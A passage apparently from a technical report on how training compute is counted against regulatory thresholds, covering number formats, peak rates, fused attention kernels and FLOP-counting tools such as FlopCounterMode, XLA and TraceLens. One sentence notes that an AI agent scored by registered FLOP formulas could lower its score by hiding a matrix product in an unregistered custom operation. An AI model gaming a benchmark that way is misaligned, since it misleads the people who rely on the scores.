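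More tokens may not close the gap entirely. Kim and colleagues argue that part of the error from quantisation persists however long training continues. They illustrate this with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25, but which the forward pass rounds to a whole number. When the master copy is below 0.5, the model uses 0, which is too low, and training pushes the copy up. Once it passes 0.5, the model uses 1, which is too high, and training pushes it back down. With small steps, the model ends up using 1 about a quarter of the time. Its average squared error is then 3/16, compared with 1/16 if it always used 0.

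*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* reports the more optimistic result that low precision need not impose a fixed limit on accuracy. It studies stochastic rounding, which rounds each number at random to one of the two nearest values, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. Kim and colleagues' example always rounds a given number the same way, which may explain much of the difference in results.

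The value of a low-precision operation also seems to depend on the size of the run. Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget, in contrast to earlier formulas of this kind. If they are right, an FP4 operation is worth relatively less in the largest runs, the runs that thresholds are meant to cover. Their experiments stop at 0.9 billion parameters and 35.8 billion tokens, so applying the prediction to those runs is a long extrapolation. The prediction is still a reason to doubt that any fixed weight would be accurate for every run.

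For a threshold on capability, there is a stronger case for counting all operations equally than for weighting them by bit length. Under weighting, a developer that switched from BF16 to FP4 could cut its declared total by almost three quarters while training a nearly identical model and saving money. Equal counting is much harder to exploit, because a developer that used BF16 to get somewhat more from each operation would give up most of its chips' speed.

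Weighted counting also needs more records, because a run can change formats partway. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used FP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the rest of a 6-trillion-token schedule. Weighting by bit length would count at least 43% of the run's FLOP, but the exact share depends on which products used FP4 in the first phase.

### The BitNet footnote

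Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting. For large models like BitNet, a 2023 language model whose weights are all −1 or +1, they suggest that the coefficient in 6PD could fall as low as 0.16. A run of 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula would then count as 2.7 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

A footnote gives the calculation. At 30 billion parameters, a multiplication and an addition together use 5.21 + 2.45 = 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in a 16-bit transformer and 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20 picojoules in BitNet. The ratio is 38.3, and 6/38.3 is about 0.16.

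This ratio compares energy use, so it can't convert one operation count into another. The energy an operation uses depends on the chip's manufacturing process, and the footnote's values are for 7-nanometre chips. The main text gives energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times, and the lower end would give 0.68 PD for the same arithmetic.

The footnote also calls the result BitNet's *inference* compute, the work of running a finished model. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the calculation should have started from 2, not 6.

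BitNet's training is much closer to ordinary training. The developer keeps a longer-format copy of every weight, rounds it to −1 or +1 for the forward pass, and applies the corrections to the longer copy. Since GPUs don't have tensor cores that multiply one-bit weights by longer inputs, researchers normally simulate these products in a 16-bit format. All three products then run in 16 bits, and the chips execute about 6PD operations.

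Special hardware could reduce this only to 4PD, which is 25 times the footnote's figure. Multiplying by −1 or +1 at most changes a sign, so the two products that contain the weights would need only additions, at 1 FLOP per parameter per token each. The third product, which gives the corrections to the weights, doesn't contain the weights themselves and would still take 2.

For such models, Erben and colleagues sensibly advise calculating the operations actually performed, which gives 6PD or 4PD. In their annex on measurement, they also say to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. When applying the study, it is better to follow these two instructions and ignore 0.16PD.

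### Which peak rate to use

Counting operations equally at every precision makes the parameter formula independent of the number format, but the hardware-based method still needs the right peak rate. Erben and colleagues recommend the data-sheet rate for the format used in training. The Commission's guidelines specify "peak theoretical performance" without mentioning a format, but their H100 example uses the BF16 rate.

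DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 × 10^12 in FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a training speed of 385 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU and is the source of the measured figures in the table.

| Method | Utilisation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak, the Commission's assumption | 50% | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
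| BF16 peak, the Commission's assumption | 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| BF16 peak, measured | 38.9% | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| FP8 peak, measured | 19.5% | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Parameter formula | | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The first estimate is almost three times the formula's result and just below the EU's threshold. Assuming 53% utilisation instead of 50% would put it above the threshold. Yet a developer following Erben and colleagues' advice would choose the FP8 rate, because DeepSeek used FP8 for most of its matrix products.

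The error comes from combining the FP8 peak with a utilisation typical of BF16 training. DeepSeek's engineers divided by the BF16 peak, so their 38.9% looks like a normal MFU even though most of the matrix products ran in FP8. Dividing the same speed by the FP8 peak gives 19.5%. Either utilisation gives the same estimate when multiplied by its own peak, because the peak rate cancels out, as it does for sparse models. The remaining gap between 3.7 and 3.3 × 10^24 comes mostly from attention, which the formula omits.

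Assumed utilisation is even less reliable for FP4 training. The FP4 phase of *Dory1.0-4B* ran only about 20% faster than it would have in BF16, although the tensor cores are at least four times as fast in FP4. Attention, communication and format conversions don't get faster when the matrix products do. If a BF16 run had an MFU of 40%, a run 20% faster would reach 48% of the BF16 peak but only 12% of an FP4 peak four times as high. Assuming 50% of the FP4 peak would then give about four times the true total.

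A run that uses two formats at once has no single peak rate on the data sheet. Suppose that 85% of the operations use FP8 and 15% BF16 on an H800. At full speed, the time per operation is the weighted average of the two times, so the combined peak is

1/(0.85/1,979 + 0.15/989) ≈ 1,720 trillion FLOP/s.

The guidelines explain how to average the peaks of different types of GPU, but not of different formats on the same GPU.

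When several models share GPUs and use different formats, for example when one trains in FP16 while another serves users in FP8, the logs don't separate their jobs. Erben and colleagues suggest applying the peak rate of the smallest format to all the jobs. They accept that this may overstate the total because they consider it the cautious choice.

With FP16 and FP8, the overstatement was at most a factor of two. If a model running in FP4 had shared the GPUs that trained Beam, the shortcut would use six times the BF16 peak. At 50% utilisation, Beam's pretraining would then come to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 24 times the result of the parameter formula. A developer can avoid this by keeping training on separate GPUs or using the parameter formula for the training job.

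### Is an integer operation a floating-point operation?

Strictly speaking, an INT8 operation is not a floating-point operation, because integers have no exponent. If someone trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 using INT8 for every multiplication by a weight matrix, a strict count of floating-point operations would include little more than attention. By DeepSeek's figures, attention is about 11% of the total, so the count would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.7 × 10^24.

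The distinction between floating-point and integer arithmetic means little in very short formats. Doubling the values that FP4 can represent gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, all whole numbers. The product of two FP4 numbers is therefore always a whole number of quarters, which an integer circuit could calculate exactly. Both formats also use scaling factors in the same way. An integer 5 with a factor of 0.02 represents 0.1, and an FP4 number is likewise multiplied by a factor shared across its block. This shared factor now provides much of the range that an exponent normally would.

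Models also seem to learn almost as much when trained with integer arithmetic as with floating-point arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Precision* fitted its formula to training with integer formats and compared the predictions with floating-point training at the same number of bits. The floating-point models followed the same trend, with only slightly lower loss than predicted.

It makes sense for a capability threshold to count both integer and floating-point operations. The Frontier Model Forum's rule explicitly includes integer operations, as did the 2023 US executive order. The Commission's paragraph on equal counting refers to "all operations" but mentions only floating-point precision, so it is unclear whether integer operations count.

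Counting every integer operation would inflate the total, however, because GPUs also use integer arithmetic to calculate memory addresses and control loops. None of this arithmetic involves the model's data, and the usual formulas leave it out. A workable rule would count multiplications and additions on weights, activations and gradients, in any number format. An INT8 matrix product would then count as 2mnk operations, the same as in BF16, and calculating a memory address would count as zero.

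## Fused attention kernels

That rule covers every number format, but it doesn't specify which of a kernel's multiplications to count. This matters most for attention, because developers usually compute it with a fused kernel that repeats some calculations and skips others that can't affect the result. The count for the same attention layer can be 1.65 × 10^12 or 3.85 × 10^12 FLOP, depending on the convention.

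### Two products and a softmax

For every token, each attention head in a layer calculates three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value. For a text of s tokens, these form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with s rows and d columns. The head then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies Q by K turned on its side. The result is an s by s matrix with a score for every pair of tokens, which takes 2s²d FLOP.
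2. It applies softmax to each row, which turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the row's total.
3. It multiplies the matrix of weights by V, for another 2s²d FLOP. Each token receives a weighted average of the values.

With h heads, the two products take 4s²dh FLOP.

For 8,192 tokens and 32 heads, the score matrix has 2.1 billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, while Q, K and V together take up 0.2 gigabytes. If each step were a separate kernel, the GPU would write the scores to main memory, read them for the softmax, write the weights and read those for the second product. Moving this data at 8 terabytes per second would take about 2.1 milliseconds, while a GPU like the ones that trained Beam can compute the two products in 0.5 milliseconds at its peak rate.

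FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the full matrix of attention scores. It takes a block of queries, typically 128, and works through the keys and values one block at a time. For each block, it computes a tile of scores in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, uses it and then discards it.

The softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a sum over the whole row, and the kernel processes only part of the row at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps three running results for each query: the highest score so far, the sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. It subtracts the highest score so far from each score before taking the exponential, which keeps the exponentials small enough to store. When a later tile contains a higher score, the kernel scales down the earlier sums to match.

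This example has one query and four keys, with scores 1, 3, 4 and 2 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40. The kernel processes two keys at a time. Powers of 2 replace powers of e to keep the numbers simple.

| | Highest score | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 |
| Scaled down by half | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| After the second tile | 4 | 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 | 11.25 + 30 + 10 = 51.25 |

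The output is 51.25/1.875, or about 27.3, which is what an ordinary softmax over all four scores would give.

The backward pass needs the attention weights, but the kernel has discarded them, so it recomputes them from Q, K and one stored number per row. The backward pass therefore has five matrix products: one to recompute the scores, and one each for the gradients of Q, K, V and the attention weights.

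### Four totals for one layer

In a layer with s = 8,192, d = 128 and h = 32, each product takes 2 × 8,192² × 128 × 32 = 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP. The forward pass takes 1.10 × 10^12 FLOP. The backward pass takes 2.75 × 10^12 with the recomputed scores and 2.20 × 10^12 without them.

The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, halves the useful work. A total can therefore include or leave out the masked pairs, and include or leave out the recomputed scores. Each of the four combinations has its users:

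- *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* leaves out both. It adds 6sdh FLOP per token for each layer, which covers six products over half the pairs.
- Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, use 4s²dh for the forward pass, multiply it by 2.5 for the backward pass, and halve both when there is a causal mask. Their speed figures therefore include the recomputed scores but leave out the masked pairs.
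- *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. This leaves no room for recomputed scores. Its attention count is twice that of Kaplan and colleagues, which *Resolving Discrepancies* attributes to ignoring the mask.
- PyTorch includes both. Debian's *flop_counter.py*, a copy of the counting code in PyTorch 2.6, lists the recomputed scores as the first step of the backward pass and has a comment saying that it doesn't account for causal attention.

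| Convention | Masked pairs | Recomputed scores | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Resolving Discrepancies* | left out | left out | 1.65 × 10^12 |
| Zadouri and colleagues | left out | included | 1.92 × 10^12 |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | included | left out | 3.30 × 10^12 |
| PyTorch 2.6 | included | included | 3.85 × 10^12 |

The first total is the useful count, and the second is close to what a FlashAttention kernel executes. PyTorch's total is about twice the executed count because it includes pairs that the kernel skips.

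The forward formula, 4s²dh, agrees well with measurements on hardware. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports measurements of a forward pass without a mask on NVIDIA's B200. The tensor cores were active for about 2,048 clock cycles per block of 256 queries and 128 keys, as the formula predicts.

Including the recomputed scores also raises the speeds that these papers report. Stashuk and colleagues measured FlashAttention-4's backward pass at 1,228 trillion FLOP/s for texts of 4,096 tokens without a mask. Counting only the four products that training requires would lower this to 982 trillion. The first figure is comparable to an HFU and the second to an MFU, so using the first to estimate useful work from chip-hours would overstate it by 25%.

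### What the mask saves

A kernel that works in tiles can't skip exactly half the pairs. Some tiles lie across the boundary between visible and masked pairs, and the tensor cores compute those tiles in full before the kernel discards the masked scores.

The waste is small for long texts but substantial for short ones. With blocks of 256 queries and 128 keys, the forward pass processes 3% more query-key pairs than the half it needs at 8,192 tokens, and 25% more at 1,024. Stashuk and colleagues reduced this by splitting each block of queries in two and skipping the half-tile in which every key comes after every query. At 1,024 tokens, this cuts the excess to 12.5%, so the chip executes a tenth fewer operations in the two products for the same model, text and output.

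Developers often pack several documents into one row to avoid padding, so they also mask pairs of tokens that belong to different documents. Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (2026), in *FLAMIA*, test their attention kernels on such rows. One row of 16,384 tokens contains a document of 8,192 tokens and 32 documents of 256 tokens each. About 35 million pairs of tokens are visible, compared with 134 million if the row were a single document with a causal mask. A developer who used only the row length in the formula would overstate the useful attention work almost fourfold, so the count also needs the document lengths.

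### Recomputation inside the kernel

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission would both let developers leave out recomputed operations. This is easy to apply to activation recomputation, which a developer switches on or off in the training configuration. The attention scores that a fused kernel recomputes are harder to classify, because recomputing them is part of the kernel's design. A developer could truthfully report that activation recomputation was off even though every attention layer repeated one matrix product in the backward pass.

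A rule that excludes recomputation "to save memory" could plausibly cover these scores. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. Storing its attention weights for a single text of 8,192 tokens would take about 2.2 terabytes, more than ten times the memory of a large GPU. FlashAttention avoids this storage by repeating a calculation, as activation recomputation does.

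However, FlashAttention also recomputes the scores to save time. In the example layer, writing the attention weights to main memory and reading them back would take about 1.1 milliseconds, while the extra matrix product that recomputes the scores takes about 0.24 milliseconds at peak speed. Developers would therefore recompute the scores even if memory were unlimited. On a strict reading, these operations would count because they are done for speed.

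It would be better to exclude any operation that repeats an earlier one on the same inputs, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, two developers could run the same kernel and report different totals because they gave different reasons for using it. Under this rule, a developer using PyTorch's counter would subtract a seventh of the attention total for the recomputed scores, then half of what remains for the mask.

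A training run can use both kinds of recomputation. With full activation recomputation, the GPU runs the forward pass twice, and then the backward kernel computes the scores a third time. Attention then takes nine matrix products instead of six, or about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP in the example layer with a causal mask, while the useful count remains 1.65 × 10^12.

### Exponentials on the ordinary cores

The conventions compared so far differ only in their FLOP counts for the matrix products. The softmax adds one exponential for each attention score, and the number of FLOP this takes depends on the kernel and the chip.

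GPUs have a special circuit for exponentials, but its speed hasn't increased as much as that of the tensor cores. In each clock cycle, one of the B200's 148 processor blocks can perform 8,192 BF16 FLOP on its tensor cores but only 16 exponentials. A tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128 needs 1,024 cycles for its two matrix products and 1,024 for the exponentials. On the previous generation, Hopper, the tensor cores were half as fast, so the exponentials took only half as long as the products.

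FlashAttention-4, which Zadouri and colleagues published in March 2026, moves some of the exponentials to the GPU's ordinary cores. To calculate 2^x, the kernel splits x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2^n only changes the exponent of a floating-point number, which takes an integer operation. For 2^f, the kernel uses a cubic polynomial, whose coefficients appear in the researchers' blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*:

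2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³.

For x = −2.7, the whole number is −3 and the fraction is 0.3. The polynomial gives 1.23110 for 2^0.3, whose true value is 1.23114. Dividing by 8 gives 0.1539. The polynomial's error is far smaller than the rounding error from converting the result to BF16.

The polynomial takes three multiply-adds, or 6 FLOP. Separating the whole number from the fraction takes three more additions or subtractions, for a total of 9 FLOP. An exponential on the special circuit usually counts as 1 FLOP. Zadouri and colleagues use the polynomial for only 10 to 25% of the entries in each row, because it also takes up registers, which hold the numbers a core is working on. In the example layer without a mask, this adds 1.7 to 4.3 billion FLOP to a forward pass of 1.1 trillion, or 0.16 to 0.39%.

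The special circuit for exponentials is twice as fast on NVIDIA's B300 as on the B200, which removes most of the reason for using the polynomial. Velikonivtsev and colleagues use the polynomial for some of the exponentials on the B200, but switch it off on the B300 when all the matrix products are in FP8. Switching it off made the kernel 17 to 33% faster. The two chips therefore execute different numbers of FLOP when training the same model on the same data with the same software.

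Other kernels calculate exponentials differently. For d = 128 without a mask, Stashuk and colleagues' kernel calculates every exponential with a cruder approximation that takes two multiply-adds, or 4 FLOP. With a causal mask, as in most language models, they keep the special circuit. In *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) replace the exponentials with rounding and integer operations, which most conventions count as zero FLOP. They designed the method for running finished models and haven't tested it in training.

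The number of operations can even depend on the text, in ways that no formula based on array sizes can predict. FlashAttention-4 scales down its running sums only when the highest score has risen enough to change them by more than a factor of 256. One of Stashuk and colleagues' kernels takes a shortcut and then recomputes any block of queries that fails a numerical check. In a test with 16,384 tokens and d = 64, one block out of 24,576 failed.

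None of this would affect a threshold in practice. If a quarter of the exponentials in Llama 3.1 405B's forward passes had used the polynomial, the training total would have risen by about 0.01%. But an exact count of executed operations would have to specify the chip and kernel version. Counting each exponential as one operation, or leaving exponentials out, avoids this with almost no loss of accuracy.

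### Merging simpler steps

Fused attention kernels change the operation count because they recompute some matrix products and skip others. Most other fused kernels merge steps that operate on each number separately, such as adding a bias and applying GELU. Merging them reduces memory traffic but doesn't change the arithmetic.

Merging kernels can save a lot of time. Velikonivtsev and colleagues merged the steps that convert attention's inputs to an 8-bit format, which reduced 17 kernel launches to one and the time from 789 to 261 microseconds. The number of FLOP would have stayed about the same. Merging can slightly increase the total if the backward pass recomputes a step that needs little computation, such as GELU, instead of storing its result.

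### Attention's share of a training run

A factor of 2.3 in attention changes a whole model's total by much less, because most of the arithmetic is in the weight matrices. Erben and colleagues compare two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula, 6PD, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and did about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens.

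The model's published dimensions explain the difference. With 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the weight matrices take 3.78 × 10^25 FLOP. Attention adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if we leave out masked pairs and recomputed scores, which reproduces the detailed figure. The long texts account for almost half of the attention total but only a twentieth of the tokens.

| What the attention count includes | Total for Llama 3.1 405B |
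|---|---|
| Visible pairs only | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Visible pairs and recomputed scores | 4.10 × 10^25 |
| All pairs | 4.33 × 10^25 |
| All pairs and recomputed scores | 4.43 × 10^25 |

The highest total is 9% above the lowest, and all four are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The gap grows in proportion to text length. The next table shows attention operations as a percentage of 6PD for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming all its training texts have the same length.

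| Tokens per text | Visible pairs only | All pairs and recomputed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4% | 10% |
| 32,768 | 17% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 67% | 156% |
| 1,048,576 | 534% | 1,247% |

At a context length of 131,072 tokens, the counting convention could determine whether a run exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run counted as 5 × 10^24 FLOP by 6PD would total 8.3 × 10^24 if only visible pairs were included, which is below the threshold, and 1.28 × 10^25 by PyTorch's method, which is above it.

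Attention also takes a larger share of the FLOP in narrower models. In *Resolving Discrepancies*, it adds 21% to the FLOP of a model with 37 million parameters and a width of 384, even with texts of only 2,048 tokens.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares a detailed count with 6PD for three Llama 2 models and texts of 4,096 tokens. The ratio of the detailed count to 6PD rises from 1.12 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 1.13 for 13 billion and 1.20 for 70 billion, although it should fall as the models get wider. This is probably because the detailed formula assumes full-size key and value matrices. In the largest model, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so these matrices are only an eighth of that size. Correcting for this lowers that model's ratio to about 1.06. A detailed formula can therefore be less accurate than 6PD if it describes the wrong architecture.

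Erben and colleagues recommend 6PD for each phase of training in most cases, and a more detailed formula if training is mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. A fixed length is a poor guide because attention's share of the computation also depends on the model's width. Developers could instead add attention whenever the ratio S/(12d) from Kaplan and colleagues exceeds, say, 5%, where S is the text length in tokens and d is the width of the whole model. They would then include attention for a narrow model trained on texts of 20,000 tokens, which a limit of 100,000 would miss.

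Newer models need other formulas because they compute less attention over long texts. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) estimates the FLOP needed to run several of them, counting only visible pairs. In GLM-5, a small additional component scores every visible pair, but the main attention step uses only the 2,048 keys with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one key in 64. DeepSeek-V4-Flash combines the latest 128 tokens with compressed versions of earlier ones. Two other models use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. For a model with 15 full-attention layers out of 60, the usual formula would count four times as many attention products as the model computes and would leave out the different arithmetic in the other 45 layers.

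## Counting tools and custom kernels

Working out a formula for every layer of a new model takes time, so developers often use software to count the FLOP. The result depends on how the software treats custom kernels, which developers write for a particular model instead of taking from a standard library.

| Tool | How it counts | Type of count | Custom kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlopCounterMode, part of PyTorch | Applies a formula to each operation as the program runs | Theoretical | Zero, unless someone registers a formula |
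| DeepSpeed's profiler and fvcore | Apply formulas to the model's layers or to a record of its forward pass | Theoretical | Usually missing |
| XLA, a compiler from Google | Adds up estimates for the operations in the compiled program | Theoretical | Depends on an estimate from the kernel's author |
| Nsight Compute, from NVIDIA | Reads counters on the GPU | Executed | Included |

### FlopCounterMode step by step

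Take the earlier example of a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns and a batch x with room for 1,000 tokens. With FlopCounterMode switched on, the line `x @ W` leads to these steps:

1. PyTorch turns the line into a basic operation called `aten.mm`, and the counter intercepts it.
2. The counter looks up `aten.mm` in its registry, a table that gives a formula for each supported operation. Here the formula is 2mnk.
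3. It reads the sizes of the two arrays and calculates 2 × 1,000 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP.
4. It adds this to the total. During the backward pass, it intercepts two more products of the same size, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^11.

This equals the theoretical count in the earlier example. The counter uses the 1,000 rows of the array, so it includes the 100 rows of padding but not the 24 empty rows that the GPU adds to fill its last tile.

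The counter also includes activation recomputation, because it intercepts every operation that PyTorch runs. With full recomputation, the total rises to 1.34 × 10^11. A developer who wants to exclude recomputation, as the European Commission allows, has to switch it off while counting.

In PyTorch 2.6, according to Debian's copy of the code, the registry has formulas for 17 operations: four kinds of matrix product, three for convolutions and ten for attention. An operation without a formula counts as zero unless PyTorch breaks it down into operations that have one. This hardly matters for steps such as GELU, but the registry also lacks formulas for the FP8 matrix product with scaling factors and the grouped product, which multiplies the matrices of many experts in one operation. A model could do most of its arithmetic in these two operations, and the counter would include almost none of it.

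Many researchers write custom kernels in Triton, a programming language similar to Python. According to the current development version of PyTorch's documentation, *FlopCounterMode* by default counts a Triton kernel but doesn't run it, so the array meant for the kernel's results keeps its old contents. The total can still be correct if every later formula uses only array sizes. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, those sizes may depend on the router's choices, so skipping a kernel could change them and make the total wrong.

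The `skip_unsupported` setting lets Triton kernels run and also affects higher-order operators, which take another function as input. Without the setting, the count fails if one of these operators has no formula. With it, the operator runs but the arithmetic inside it goes uncounted, and PyTorch prints a warning and adds the operator to a list of unsupported operations. Ordinary custom operations without a formula run and count as zero either way, and the documentation doesn't specify a warning for them. The setting is new; PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* page for release 2.14 has neither the setting nor the list.

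### A missing formula in a mixture-of-experts model

DeepSeek-V3's dimensions show how much computation a counting tool can miss if it lacks one formula. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, the router sends each token to eight of 256 experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The chosen experts therefore make up 58 × 8 × 44 million = 20.4 billion of the model's 37 billion active parameters.

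Suppose a developer trains such a model on 14.8 trillion tokens, puts the matrix multiplications of the chosen experts into one custom kernel, and counts the FLOP with FlopCounterMode. The table leaves out attention between tokens.

| Formula for the expert kernel | Reported FLOP | Share of the correct count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Forward pass only | 2.1 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Forward and backward pass | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
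| Both passes, but for all 256 experts | 6.0 × 10^25 | about 1,800% |

The second row is an easy mistake to make, because a custom kernel's backward pass is usually a separate kernel that needs its own formula. The last row can result from a formula that uses the size of the weight array, which includes all 256 experts regardless of how many each token uses. A correct formula needs the total number of times an expert processes a token.

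If a model with the same proportions had a correct total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the tool would report 9 × 10^24 without the expert formula. The reported MFU would also fall, for example from 40% to 18%. An unusually low MFU can therefore suggest a missing formula, but it isn't proof. Beam's average MFU was also 18%, even though its developers used a parameter formula that included the experts.

### Formulas and hand counts

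A developer who writes a custom operation can add its formula to the registry with a few lines of code. PyTorch 2.6 then checks that the target is a PyTorch operation and that it doesn't already have a formula, but it doesn't compare the formula with the kernel. The development documentation gives an example formula that returns zero, meant for operations with negligible arithmetic. The tool would accept the same formula for a kernel that does half the arithmetic in a training run.

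Kladny and colleagues extended the registry for their study of models with many small experts, adding formulas for operations that PyTorch didn't cover or, in their view, modelled poorly. The published formulas show how the team calculated its totals, but not whether the kernels perform that many operations.

Chen and colleagues use registered formulas to score AI agents, and they count operations in the uncompiled model. PyTorch's compiler can merge operations into new Triton kernels, so counting before compilation keeps the original operations recognisable. Because the count omits unregistered operations, an agent could in principle lower its score just by moving a matrix product into a custom operation, unless the benchmark's other checks prevented it.

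Hoover and colleagues used a PyTorch counter to apply their counting rules to every operation in the rival neural networks. The search in CRAM, their puzzle solver, runs in Triton kernels that were "invisible to the counter", so they counted its operations by hand, working line by line through a transcription of the kernels.

Hoover and colleagues count an average of 2.0 × 10^9 FLOP per Sudoku puzzle. Array sizes alone would not have been enough to get this figure, because a search ends at the first move that passes a stopping test, so the total depends on how long each search runs. They published the code, so others can repeat the count.

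*Counting Without Running* (2025) tests whether language models can work out how many FLOP a GPU kernel performs the first time it runs. The model receives the kernel's name, the source code, the compilation commands, the program's inputs and the number of parallel threads. A human reviewer would need the same information, because the inputs and compilation options can determine how often a loop repeats and which parts of the code run. The test covers only 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and excludes FP16 and FP8, so it would leave out most of the work in a modern training kernel.

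Compiler-generated kernels have no human author to supply a FLOP formula. TraceLens, AMD's tool for analysing recordings of GPU activity, estimates their FLOP from their names. *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (AMD, 2026) gives the example `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2`. The name shows that the kernel merges a multiplication with the activation function SiLU. TraceLens counts 1 FLOP per element for the multiplication and 4 for SiLU, which gives 1.34 billion FLOP for 268 million elements.

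The method fails if the names contain no such information. By default, PyTorch 2.4 and 2.5 give these kernels generic names such as `triton_0`, and TraceLens then reports zero FLOP for the same arithmetic. Descriptive names can also be incomplete. In AMD's example model, one kernel normalises 67 million numbers, and a second does the same with one extra addition per number. "Add" appears once in each name, so TraceLens reports 0.47 billion FLOP for each kernel. These errors have little effect on a whole model's total, because TraceLens handles matrix products separately.

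### Counting by layer

Before FlopCounterMode, most PyTorch counting tools worked from the model's layers or from a record of its forward pass. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, the forum post that introduced FlopCounterMode's design, explains that tools recognising only ready-made layers miss a matrix product written directly as `torch.mm`. According to the post, Meta's fvcore library could capture such operations, but neither it nor Microsoft's DeepSpeed profiler could count the backward pass.

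People therefore usually doubled the forward count to estimate the backward pass. This is slightly too high even for an ordinary network, because the first layer doesn't need to pass the error back. In the post's example, the small image model ResNet-18, the first layer needs as many FLOP backward as forward, so doubling the forward count would overstate the total by 0.1 billion FLOP. The overestimate is larger if the developer freezes some of the weights, since the GPU then doesn't need to calculate their corrections.

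The new counter solved these problems in 130 lines of code, but its first version counted each multiply-add as one operation. A reader pointed out that the results had to be doubled to give FLOP, and doubling them also made them agree with XLA's.

The post also explains that the counter doesn't track Strassen's method or other algorithms that save operations. The counter is mainly meant to give a quick estimate of how close a program comes to the GPU's peak speed, which doesn't require the accuracy that a developer close to a legal threshold might need.

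PyTorch also has a separate profiler, which records how long operations take and can estimate their FLOP. A user reported in *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True* that its results didn't match its documentation. The documentation says the profiler estimates FLOP for matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution. The user tested 12 operations on arrays of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in PyTorch 2.5.1:

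| Operation | Reported FLOP |
|---|---|
| Matrix product | 2,000,000,000 |
| Addition, multiplication | 1,000,000 each |
| Division, square root, exponential, tanh and five others | 0 |

Dividing a million-element array by 2 would therefore count as zero, while multiplying it by 0.5 would count as a million FLOP. For a large language model, the difference is negligible. More seriously, the documentation doesn't mention fused attention. If the profiler has no formula for it, the total will be too low, especially for long texts.

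### Compiler estimates

XLA compiles models written in PyTorch or JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing. It first translates the model into a graph of operations. According to *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, a component called HloCostAnalysis then adds up the cost of each operation in the graph. XLA uses the total to predict running time and decide which operations to merge. The total is still a theoretical count, because XLA estimates it from the program and doesn't measure it on the chip.

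Custom kernels appear in this graph as custom calls. OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* describes a custom call as an external operation whose implementation the program registers separately, at run time. The graph therefore doesn't contain the kernel's arithmetic, and XLA can't derive the FLOP from it. In Pallas, JAX's extension for writing custom kernels, developers can supply a cost estimate, but the JAX documentation lists it as optional.

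A missing estimate can also distort MFU figures that rely on the compiler's FLOP count, such as those in *CCL-Bench* for TPUs. If a model's attention runs in a custom kernel without an estimate, its MFU will look too low because the count leaves out work the TPUs did.

Google has recently made custom calls easier to inspect. Google Open Source Blog's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) says that they used to be "completely obscured" in the compiler's graphs, and that two new settings reveal the code inside. OpenXLA's *custom call profiling* says the settings require recent software. The standard Python version on some of Google's cloud machines limits JAX to an older release, which can come with a TPU library that doesn't recognise the settings. A reviewer with the right versions can examine the kernel's steps, but still has to decide which operations to count.

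### Hardware counters

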